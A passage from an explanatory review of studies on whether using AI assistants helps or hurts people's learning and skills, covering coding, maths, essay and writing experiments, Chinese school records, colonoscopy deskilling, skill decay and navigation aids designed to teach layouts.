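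The gap was largest on questions about debugging, where people had to find out why code failed, and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think the reason is practice. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. The researchers hadn't planned the breakdown by question type in advance. The debugging result matters here because finding a fault requires knowing what each part of the code should do and how the parts affect each other, which is much of what a mental model provides.

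Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people with AI into six patterns of use.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
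| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, slightly more than the programmers without AI, and the other 12 averaged 33%. The groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. Still, the slowest group learned least, so time spent with an assistant is a poor guide to learning. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

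### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In two of them, people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so people only had to type "answer?" to get the solution. After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more. The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test.

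The table shows how people did on the final three problems, which nobody had help with.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI could pass that check by copying answers, so weaker participants stayed in the AI group and were removed from the other. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a short test given before the AI was available. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to six (0.20 SD), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

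Participants gained nothing by skipping a problem and weren't penalized for wrong answers, so those who skipped had decided not to try. In all three experiments, the difference in skipping was about half the difference in solving. As much as half of the apparent loss could therefore come from people giving up on problems they were able to solve. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder.

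People may also have resented losing a helper halfway through a low-paid online task. In the later two experiments, the comparison group lost a sidebar too, but it contained only general tips or solutions they had already seen, so few people would have minded losing it. The test followed immediately, and Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

### Students who learned more with AI

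In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay of about 500 words. All had the same introductory reading and could search the web. One group could also use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open. Supervisors watched both groups.

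On a five-question test immediately afterwards, students without AI answered 56.3% correctly. Access to AI raised this by 6.7 percentage points, or 0.27 SD. A week later, all the students took a longer test and wrote a second essay without any help. Those who had been allowed AI were still 5.1 points ahead, again 0.27 SD. Only about two thirds of them had used the ChatGPT account, and the estimated gain for those who used it because they were allowed to was about 0.4 SD.

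Roughly 17% of students with access broke the rules, compared with 5% of the others. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain up to a third of the gain on the first test. Cheating is less likely to explain the gain a week later.

Students who were allowed to use AI wrote only slightly better essays with it than the other group did. In the unaided essays a week later, they wrote more clearly (0.30 SD) and kept closer to the question (0.26 SD). Their essays may also have been more accurate and used more evidence, but those differences could be due to chance.

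About half of the students who used the AI had it explain things or otherwise worked alongside it, and about a third had it do the work. Compared with students who had no AI, those who had it do the work wrote first essays that were 0.54 SD better, but their unaided essays a week later were no better. Their test scores were 0.33 SD higher at first and 0.19 SD higher a week later, though the later difference could be due to chance. The students who worked alongside the AI scored 0.44 SD higher at first and 0.29 SD higher a week later. So even the students who had the AI do the work showed no sign of having learned less than students without it, but the subgroups were small, with about 35 people working alongside the AI and 23 having it do the work.

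*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain in a skill rather than in knowledge of a set of facts. In the study, 2,238 people had a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing. One group then practised by rewriting a bad cover letter alone, another practised with an AI tool that instantly rewrote the letter according to the same principles, and a third didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI.

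People who had practised with the tool typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone, and reported less effort. They still wrote better letters on the test, by 0.38 SD, and the advantage was about the same a day later. Separate readers, who didn't know how anyone had practised, preferred their letters 54% of the time, compared with 50% for letters by people who had practised alone.

In a further experiment, people who looked at a letter the tool had rewritten but did not practise improved as much as people who used the tool. Lira and colleagues conclude that people learned from the AI's examples.

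### Homework in a Chinese county

These experiments lasted a few hours at most. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of school records on 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. Pupils began using AI at different times. The researchers compared the change in each pupil's results after starting with the change over the same months among pupils who never started.

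Six to ten months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher, and they finished an assignment in about 45 minutes, compared with 64 before. But their scores on monthly exams, which they took without AI, were 20% lower. Pupils who had used AI for two years or more scored 24% lower on the senior high school entrance exam and 18% lower on the college entrance exam.

Most of the loss occurred among pupils who finished their homework faster than almost anyone without AI. After more than five months of use, 81% of AI users were in this group. These pupils scored high on homework but poorly in exams. AI users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as pupils without AI who took equally long. These AI users had average results before they started using AI, so they don't seem to have been unusually able.

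The estimated losses are unusually large. Pupils' average score across subjects on monthly exams fell by 1.4 SD, and their mathematics score fell by 0.84 SD. By comparison, Contractor and Reyes cite a median effect of 0.10 SD across 747 randomized trials in education. AI saved these pupils only two or three hours of homework a week, around 5% or 6% of their study time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that homework teaches more per hour than most study, and that these pupils probably used AI for other schoolwork too.

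Nobody assigned these pupils to use AI, and they reported their own starting dates in a June 2025 survey. A pupil who loses interest in school might both start copying homework from a chatbot and do badly in exams. Strömberg and colleagues point out that average scores almost never fell by 20% in six months among pupils who weren't using AI, even in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone was. Lost interest is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it could explain some of it, which makes the size of the effect less certain than its direction.

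### The way people use AI, or the people

These studies suggest that people learn when they ask an AI for explanations but not when they ask it for answers. That may well be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on the effect of having access to AI, because researchers assigned access at random but let participants choose how to use it. Someone who asks how Trio works may be more curious or more skilled than someone who pastes in the whole task, and might have scored higher even without AI.

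In the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, 27% for hints or clarification, and 12% not at all. Those who used it mainly for answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who didn't use it solved 89%. The comparison group solved 77%.

The 37 people who ignored the AI practised unaided, just like the comparison group, yet their solve rate was 12 percentage points higher. AI can't have caused the difference. They were probably more motivated or better at harder fractions than the average participant, and the initial test of three easy problems didn't pick this up, since all the groups did about equally well on it.

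This also allows a fairer estimate of the effect of using the AI. Because people were assigned to groups at random, about 12% of the comparison group would presumably have ignored the AI too. If those people also solved 89%, the remaining 88% of the comparison group solved about 75%. The people who used the AI, for answers or hints, solved 68% on average. On these assumptions, using the AI lowered the share solved by about seven points, while comparing answer-seekers directly with the whole comparison group gives a drop of 12. The same calculation isn't possible for answer-seekers alone, because nobody knows which members of the comparison group would have asked for answers.

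The same caution applies to the six patterns among Shen and Tamkin's programmers. Differences in skill alone can't explain the results, because the group with AI scored 15 points lower overall than the group without it. AI must have lowered some scores, possibly including those of the 12 programmers who averaged 69%. If those 12 were the stronger programmers, they might have scored 80% without AI. In its account of the study, Anthropic acknowledges that the analysis doesn't show that the patterns caused the scores.

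Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) found in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* that students who pasted practice questions into a chatbot attempted more questions but did worse in the final exam. Women with high grades pasted questions in least often and had the best results, though they might have done best anyway.

Researchers can get around the problem by randomly varying how tempting it is to ask for help. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, did this with 124 people who solved logic puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. People solved some puzzles unaided, then worked for 20 minutes with or without help, then solved more unaided. The help came from a simulated AI that revealed the position of one object per request and was always right. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost either 0.1 or 0.18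 points for each request.

People with cheap help asked for it about twice as often as people with expensive help. Between the first and last phases, the number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.32, compared with 1.66 for people with expensive help and 1.95 for people with none. Critics of direct answers would predict this order, but the difference between cheap help and none passed only a lenient statistical test. All three groups were equally accurate in the end, though people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none.

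Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help, while the number of requests made no difference. This again depends on what people chose to do, and Wu and colleagues describe it as an association. Another puzzle experiment, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), recorded each person's first move and their confidence in it before the AI became available, as a rough control for prior ability. This helps somewhat, but a brief check can miss a lot, as the people who ignored the AI in the fractions experiment show.

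### What people think they have learned

These experiments give little support to one argument against directive answers, that people don't notice how little they have learned. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study rated their own learning lower if they had used AI, and some said they had felt lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. People who practised cover letters with AI thought they had learned about as much as the others, but they had learned more.

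After the second test, Contractor and Reyes asked students how many questions they had got right, and how many they would have got right in the other group. Students in both groups guessed that they had answered about 37% correctly, although the average was 51%. Students who had been allowed to use AI thought it had added 3.8 percentage points to their score, close to the real gain of 5.1, while those who had not been allowed to use it thought it would have added 25 points.

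These students had just taken the test, so they had more information than a borrower who has read an assistant's advice and must decide whether to rely on memory. People with no direct experience seem to misjudge AI in both directions. When Lira and colleagues described their experiment to 150 other people, 65% predicted that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI.

Knowing the risk may not change what people do. When Contractor and Reyes asked students how AI affects learning, over half of those whose answers they could classify wrote that the effect depends on how people use it. Many of the students with access had the AI write for them anyway. Strömberg and colleagues think the pupils in China whose exam scores fell gradually over about six months may not have connected the decline with AI.

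### Why the results conflict

Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments in which people learned with AI and then took a test without it. The pooled average was a gain of 0.18 SD. One estimate, from an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, was a loss of 0.19 SD among pupils who practised mathematics with plain GPT-4. Another was a gain of 0.34 SD from a tutor based on a course textbook.

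That average is a poor guide to what an ordinary assistant does. In several of the experiments, teachers supervised the use of AI or researchers had designed it to teach. The 13 experiments also don't include those by Shen and Tamkin or by Liu and colleagues, and adding them would lower the average. The differences between the experiments are more useful than the average.

| Experiment | What the AI could supply | What the comparison group had | What the test required | Effect of AI on the test |
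|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Complete code | Instructions, web search and error messages | Concepts, reading code and debugging | −0.74 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | The answer | The correct solution after each mistake | Similar problems | −0.20 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | Explanations or a complete essay | Web search and the same reading | Facts and concepts | 0.27 SD |
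| Lira and colleagues, first writing experiment | A rewritten letter | The same lesson, but no feedback | A similar letter | 0.38 SD |

One explanation is that people learn less when the AI can do the practice for them. FutureEd describes a study of mathematics students by Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) that supports this. After ChatGPT's release, students in supervised exams did worse on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, but not on graphing problems, which are harder to paste. Without supervision, they did better on the word problems. The researchers couldn't see whether anyone used AI, but a general decline in mathematics should have affected both kinds of problem.

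However, the AI could do the practice for people in all four experiments in the table, and in two of them people learned more. People may learn more when the finished work shows them what they need to learn. The answer to the fraction problem above, 5/16, doesn't show how to reach it. A rewritten cover letter shows all five principles, and a reader can copy them. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, drafting an essay was perhaps not the best way to learn about carbon capture. Students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, and the test was about what they had read.

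This explanation holds only if people read what the AI produces. Of the people who practised writing cover letters with AI, 95% edited its version before submitting it. The Chinese pupils seem to have behaved differently. Their largest losses were in subjects such as politics and geography, where a chatbot's answers presumably contain explanations worth reading.

How much people learn with AI also depends partly on how long they spend on the task. Contractor and Reyes's students had no better use for their 35 minutes, and both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task. They therefore describe their result as a gain in learning per minute, and warn that students elsewhere might use AI to finish sooner. Chinese pupils did finish sooner, and those who didn't save much time lost little learning. Franco and colleagues found that studying with AI displaced other study and left exam results unchanged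 overall. But differences in time can't explain all the differences in learning. Shen and Tamkin's two groups took almost equally long, and Lira and colleagues' participants learned more from AI in slightly less time.

People's reasons for learning may explain some of the differences that time does not. Contractor and Reyes's students knew a test would follow and earned tickets in a prize draw for correct answers. Liu and colleagues' participants earned the same whatever they did. They knew they would have the AI for only some of the problems, but got no warning before it disappeared. The programmers knew about the quiz, according to Anthropic, but had been told to hurry. One wrote afterwards that they had wanted to understand Trio better than the time allowed. Expecting a test also helped people who were forced to offload in Grinschgl and colleagues' copying task.

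AI also looks better when it is compared with a poor alternative. In Lira and colleagues' first writing experiment, people who practised alone got no feedback, and a day later they wrote no better than people who hadn't practised. By contrast, the people who never had AI in Liu and colleagues' experiments saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, and the programmers without AI could run their code and see what went wrong.

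A weak comparison can't explain all of the gain in writing, though. In another experiment with 2,997 people, Lira and colleagues compared the AI with personal feedback from professional editors. People who used the AI still scored 0.20 SD higher on the test. But the scores measured how closely a letter followed the five principles built into the tool. When other readers judged which applicants they would interview, letters from the two groups did equally well.

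Finally, the tests measured different things. The best-known study in this area, by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT in 2025, used EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. Strömberg and colleagues summarise it as showing reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with ChatGPT. The study had 54 students, 18 in each group, and those with ChatGPT were less likely to remember a sentence from their own essays. Wu and colleagues cite it as a sign that AI help may weaken later unaided writing, but groups this small can't establish that. It is better evidence that people engage less with text they didn't compose, which doesn't show that they have lost an ability.

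The other experiments mostly asked people to recall what they had studied or to repeat a task they had just practised. But a borrower who has to sell the house early needs to work out what the change means for the loan. Debugging is the most similar task tested, because the programmer has to explain why something failed, and the programmers with AI fell furthest behind on it.

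## Whether regular AI use weakens skills people already have

A programmer who lets an AI write unfamiliar code may fail to learn from it, but hasn't lost a skill they already had. To show deskilling, researchers need to test the same people without AI before and after they start using it, and compare them with a similar group that never gets access to it. None of the main studies so far has done both.

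### Four weeks of judging the news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 67 American and British adults judged whether news headlines, each shown with a picture, were real or fake. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, people judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again, then judged four new items alone. The chatbot used GPT-4o and web search, and the researchers told it to persuade people of the right answer. They had removed the six items it got wrong, so it was more reliable than an ordinary assistant.

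People were 21 percentage points more accurate after talking to the chatbot. But on the new items that followed, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first.

The starting figure for this decline comes from the end of the first session, when people had already used the chatbot, although MIT News, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, describes it as a decline from before the study started. People's judgments at the beginning of each session are a better guide to lasting skill, and those fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues think that fatigue or short-term dependence on the chatbot explains at least part of the steeper fall, and that people partly recovered between sessions.

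Everyone in the study had the chatbot, and the researchers list the lack of a control group as a limitation. People without the chatbot might also have got worse by the third session, perhaps from boredom. Participants earned a flat fee and a bonus for finishing, so being more accurate didn't raise their pay.

The items in later sessions might also have been harder. Each set contained two real and two fake items, drawn at random from a pool of only 49, and the paper describes no attempt to match the sets for difficulty. Accuracy fell by about 13 points per session on fake items but barely changed on real ones. More convincing fakes in the later sessions would produce the same pattern.

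Eighteen of the 67 participants were sceptical of the AI at first but later said that it had taught them to spot false news. MIT News reports that they felt they were improving as their performance declined. However, the decline is an average for all 67, so some of the 18 may really have improved. The researchers grouped participants by their written answers, and the grouping looks unreliable because the paper uses participant 48 as an example both of people who grew more sceptical of the AI and of people who came to depend on it.

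Valdemar Danry told MIT News that AIs that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" help people learn. But everyone in the study used the same chatbot, rather than being assigned to one that asked or one that told. A language model then labelled each conversation with up to 21 strategies, and the researchers correlated these with accuracy on fake items. Guiding questions had a correlation of 0.29 with unaided accuracy afterwards, but with so many strategies, one or two results of that strength could easily arise by chance.

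Guiding questions had an even stronger correlation (0.46) with accuracy before the conversations. Rani and colleagues suggest that people may have learned from the questions over the weeks. But the chatbot argued with people who were wrong and agreed with people who were right, so people who were already accurate probably had different conversations from the start. Questions about how confident people were, by contrast, correlated with worse accuracy when they worked alone afterwards (−0.42).

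### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the video screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so they had established skills before the AI was introduced. The AI was then on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months before its introduction with those on AI-off days in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell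 from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The days with AI were chosen at random, but the centres that adopted it and their adoption dates were not. No centres continued without AI for comparison, so the study is observational, and another change that winter could explain the drop.

The centres were much busier in the second period, when they performed 1,382 colonoscopies, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the drop in detection remained. But they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether busier doctors had hurried.

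With the AI switched on, the doctors' detection rate was 25.3%, no better than before they had AI, although randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight points on average. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, they should have beaten their old rate when using AI. A heavier workload, or patients with fewer adenomas, would have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because using it had already weakened the unaided work of the doctors in those trials.

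The drop was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. If all the doctors had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the five women account for about two thirds of that shortfall. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues accept that these falls could have occurred because an unusually good three months is often followed by a more ordinary three.

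Another objection, reported by Margondai and colleagues, is that the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall, which would be surprising if doctors had lost skill. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the data are compatible with a drop of almost half. Doctors may also still find large growths after they begin to miss small ones.

In their reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues called the study hypothesis-generating. That seems right, since the study gives good reason to test for deskilling but doesn't reliably show how much occurs.

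### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

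| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the data fit anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a modest loss is still possible. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss. Some of them also did very few colonoscopies in the last stage.

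Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they had never relied on it much. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, which doctors may be most likely to miss.

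Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and for much longer. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed 53 doctors at a hospital that had AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Over three years, their detection rates in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors with high initial rates kept improving. This is encouraging, but an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the study involved a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI. All the doctors had access to AI, so nobody knows whether they would have improved more without it.

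Doctors in the Japanese study found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. A letter about the results, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. That would be a serious problem with doctors' attention while the AI is on, but it would not mean they had lost any skill.

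### Evidence from other work

Outside medicine, most of the evidence comes from workers' own accounts. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some junior recruiters feared that they couldn't do parts of their job without AI, while other recruiters described using it to learn new skills. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports "skill erosion" over three rounds of a survey, but infers it from people's confidence in solving problems and checking answers. That confidence can fall without any loss of skill if people become more realistic about their abilities.

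*Generative AI in Action* (2026) has a much stronger design, a randomised experiment with customer-service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The AI helped agents respond faster overall, although top performers who used it became slower in the later stages of a conversation. The researchers leave deskilling to future work. To study it, they would need to take the assistant away for a while and compare the agents who had used it with those who never had it.

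### How skills fade

Research on skill decay, the loss of skills people stop practising, gives some idea of what to expect. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners tested a year after training had kept about 76% of their gain in speed, 68% of their reduction in errors and 60% of their improvement in quality. These estimates are too uncertain to establish that quality fades faster than speed. The types of error differed more clearly, as the beginners dropped needles and threads more often than just after training but were no more likely to puncture the practice tube unnecessarily.

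Practice makes a large difference. *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills* describes an experiment in which people trained in suturing and were then randomly assigned to practise at home or stop. The table gives their median time to complete the task.

| Group | Before training | After training | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept practising | 661 seconds | 218 seconds | 189 seconds |
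| Stopped practising | 611 seconds | 196 seconds | 309 seconds |

Those who stopped were still about twice as fast as before they trained. This experiment shows that practice prevents decay, but it doesn't show that practice restores a skill that has already faded. The Bjorks' theory predicts that practice should restore it quickly, because a well-entrenched memory is easier to relearn. *Cognitive training for the prevention of skill decay* (Kelc, Vogrin and Kelc, 2020) recommends that surgeons who can't operate rehearse procedures in their heads.

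On this account, the skills most at risk from AI are those people learned recently and then hand over completely. A trainee mortgage adviser who always lets an assistant compare loans should lose that skill sooner than someone who compared them by hand for 20 years and still does so weekly. This prediction is tentative because the research concentrates on trainees and manual procedures. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*, a review, found few studies designed mainly to measure decay and little data on senior doctors.

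Lack of practice probably doesn't explain the results in Poland. The doctors performed at least 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so they were still practising regularly. Three short sessions with a chatbot also gave people little opportunity to forget how to judge the news. If AI caused either decline, it probably changed how people approached the task before it changed what they knew.

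### Lost knowledge or lost effort

A mortgage adviser who has used an assistant for a year might overlook an exit fee when working alone. Suppose a colleague then asks what would happen if the client sold the house early. If the adviser immediately mentions the fee, they still have the mental model but failed to use it, whereas an adviser who can't see why the date of sale matters has lost part of the model.

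Researchers could separate the possibilities in much the same way:

| What has changed | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Part of the mental model has gone | People still fail when they have time, a reason to try and a warning that the AI is off, and they can't work out what a new fact changes |
| Attention has shifted | People miss the problem when they have to find it, but understand it as soon as someone points it out |
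| Effort or motivation has fallen | People do as well as before once accuracy earns them something |

None of the studies of doctors or news readers included these checks. Detection rates are especially hard to interpret, because a doctor can miss an adenoma by failing to recognise it, looking elsewhere or hurrying. Researchers could show doctors short clips with an adenoma in plain view. If the doctors recognised adenomas in the clips as well as before but found fewer in patients, their knowledge would be intact and their searching would have changed.

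There is some evidence that AI affects how doctors search. In a letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less over the bowel wall when AI was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors wait for the AI's marks and stop searching systematically. In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may reasonably spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing hidden areas and deciding what to do next. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors' unaided skills lapse, so they recommend regular practice with the AI off.

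Reduced effort or attention may also explain some results from outside medicine, such as Liu and colleagues' participants giving up sooner and the Montreal drivers noticing fewer landmarks. Missing a cancer or an exit fee does about the same immediate harm whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. A warning or an incentive might restore effort within a day, while a lost mental model has to be relearned.

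The US Veterans Health Administration nearly had the data to settle whether AI deskills doctors. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that the network randomly gave AI to 42 facilities and compared them with 97 others. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where they did not. Switching the AI off for a few weeks would have shown whether its users had become worse than their colleagues at finding adenomas without it. Jason Dominitz, who led the study, regards deskilling as an open question. But the network has since bought the AI for all its facilities, so it no longer has a group without AI for comparison.

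## Navigation aids redesigned to teach the layout

Few people would give up phone navigation to learn a town better, so some researchers have kept the guidance and changed its form. Their designs name landmarks in the instructions, show more of the surrounding layout or let people choose their own turns. If one of these designs teaches people the layout without delaying them or getting them lost, navigation aids do not have to weaken people's understanding of a place.

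### A direction without turns

Microsoft built the phone app Soundscape for people with impaired sight. It plays a continuous sound that seems to come from the destination and adds a high "ting" when the phone points within 22.5 degrees of it. Users know what direction the destination is in but have to work out which paths lead there.

Clemenson and colleagues, some of whom worked at Microsoft, tested the app on 53 sighted people in a scavenger hunt across part of the company's campus. Participants had to find five places, including a basketball court and a hidden door. Twenty-four were interns who had arrived less than three weeks earlier, and the other 29 had worked there for at least six months. The researchers randomly assigned them to follow either the sound or spoken turn-by-turn directions. An experimenter read the directions aloud because navigation apps couldn't time them accurately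 on footpaths.

Afterwards, everyone pointed to the five places from the starting point and from a new spot, then marked them on an unlabelled map. The table shows their average errors.

| Test | Newcomers, sound | Newcomers, spoken turns | Experienced staff, sound | Experienced staff, spoken turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing from the start | 17° | 37° | 22° | 21° |
| Pointing from a new spot | 34° | 51° | 31° | 35° |
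| Marking places on the map | 86 m | 178 m | 88 m | 108 m |

Newcomers who followed the sound knew the layout much better than those who followed spoken turns. For experienced staff, the kind of guidance made little difference. Clemenson and colleagues think the staff already had a mental map of the campus. Before the hunt, though, the staff had pointed to the five places no more accurately than the newcomers. Perhaps they didn't know where these particular places were but could fit them into their map once they found them.

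All three gaps among newcomers are larger than 1 SD, about three times the average gap that Miola and colleagues found between people with and without GPS. Chance probably exaggerated these gaps because there were so few newcomers. Clemenson and colleagues calculated that they needed 80 participants to detect a medium-sized effect. The difference in how much newcomers improved at pointing from the start was not statistically significant. Nobody in the study walked without guidance, so the sound may still teach people less than finding their own way would.

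The sound also let people choose their own path while indicating the direction of each place, which is close to what the pointing tests measured.

### Direction without a choice

Other experiments gave people directional cues but no choice of route. In one, the treadmill experiment by Yüksel and colleagues, a compass made no clear difference to students who followed marked paths. The researchers wondered whether a compass was too abstract, so in a second experiment they gave some students a compass and others a mountain range visible from most of the virtual campus.

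Students who had the mountains as a cue pointed to buildings with an average error of 33 degrees, compared with 40 for those who had the compass. The data were about 1.5 times as likely if the two cues were equally useful than if they differed, which is weak evidence. Many students had barely noticed where the cue was. When they had to point towards the mountains or in the compass direction, their average error was 63 degrees, compared with the 90 expected from guessing.

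Yüksel and colleagues conclude that a fixed direction doesn't help people learn a new layout, but may help them use one they already know. They cite an earlier experiment in which a compass helped people point to familiar places around Philadelphia but not to places they had just learned inside a building.

Liu, Singh and Lin (2022) had a slightly better result in *Using virtual global landmark to improve incidental spatial learning*. They asked 55 students to walk a set route through a virtual park while following spoken directions. Some could always see a distant landmark, because its silhouette appeared whenever something blocked the view. All the students then had to draw a map, which they hadn't expected. The angles between places were 88% accurate in the maps of students who had seen the silhouette and 83% accurate in the others, but the two groups remembered about the same number of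 places.

The students with the silhouette also took longer to finish the walk, 268 seconds compared with 213 for the others. Liu, Singh and Lin adjusted for the extra time and interpret it as a sign of greater attention, but it might be a drawback for someone walking to work. Yüksel's students knew they would be tested, so they already had a reason to pay attention. The silhouette may mainly help people who would otherwise not look around.

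In a separate experiment that year, Liu and colleagues showed the silhouettes only after 27 students had explored the park. When the students then had to find places there, they walked an average of 23.5 metres with the silhouettes and 33.6 metres without them. This supports the idea that direction helps people use what they already know, but it isn't evidence of learning, because the students had the silhouettes during the test. They also looked at nearby landmarks less than half as often when the silhouettes were visible, so they might learn less about their immediate surroundings if the silhouettes were always there.

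Since direction alone did so little in these experiments, the newcomers at Microsoft probably learned more at least partly because they chose their own paths. Researchers could test this by playing the same sound to two groups and letting only one group leave a marked route.

### Instructions that name landmarks

Drivers in heavy traffic may not want to choose their own route. Gramann, Hoepner and Karrer-Gauss (2017), in *Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems*, kept turn-by-turn instructions and changed only their wording. In a driving simulator, one group heard standard instructions such as "Please turn right at the next intersection." A second group heard the name of a building and a remark about its use, such as "Please turn right at the concert hall. Here you can attend concerts." For a third group, the remark mentioned something the driver liked,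 such as a favourite film at the cinema.

The route had seven turns and took about eight minutes. Soon afterwards, the drivers drove it again without help. Those who had heard standard instructions made 4.9 errors on average, compared with 2.3 for those who had heard about buildings and 1.5 for those who had heard personal remarks. The last two figures did not differ significantly, so there is no clear evidence that personal remarks work better than information about buildings.

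Drivers who had heard standard instructions were especially bad at recognising the buildings where they had turned and recalling which way they had gone. Gramann and colleagues suggest that the words "next intersection" drew drivers' attention to the junction and away from its surroundings.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Twelve of the 58 participants were left out of the analysis, mostly because the simulator made them sick. All the tests took place within an hour, so they can't show how long the benefit lasts. Hearing a building's name might also have been enough to make it memorable, regardless of what followed. But the repeat drive is a fair unaided test, and the difference in errors is large.

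However, the repeat drive tested only route knowledge. The drivers' sketch maps were too poor for Gramann and colleagues to measure survey knowledge, so nobody knows whether these drivers could have found a way around a closed street.

### Showing more of the layout

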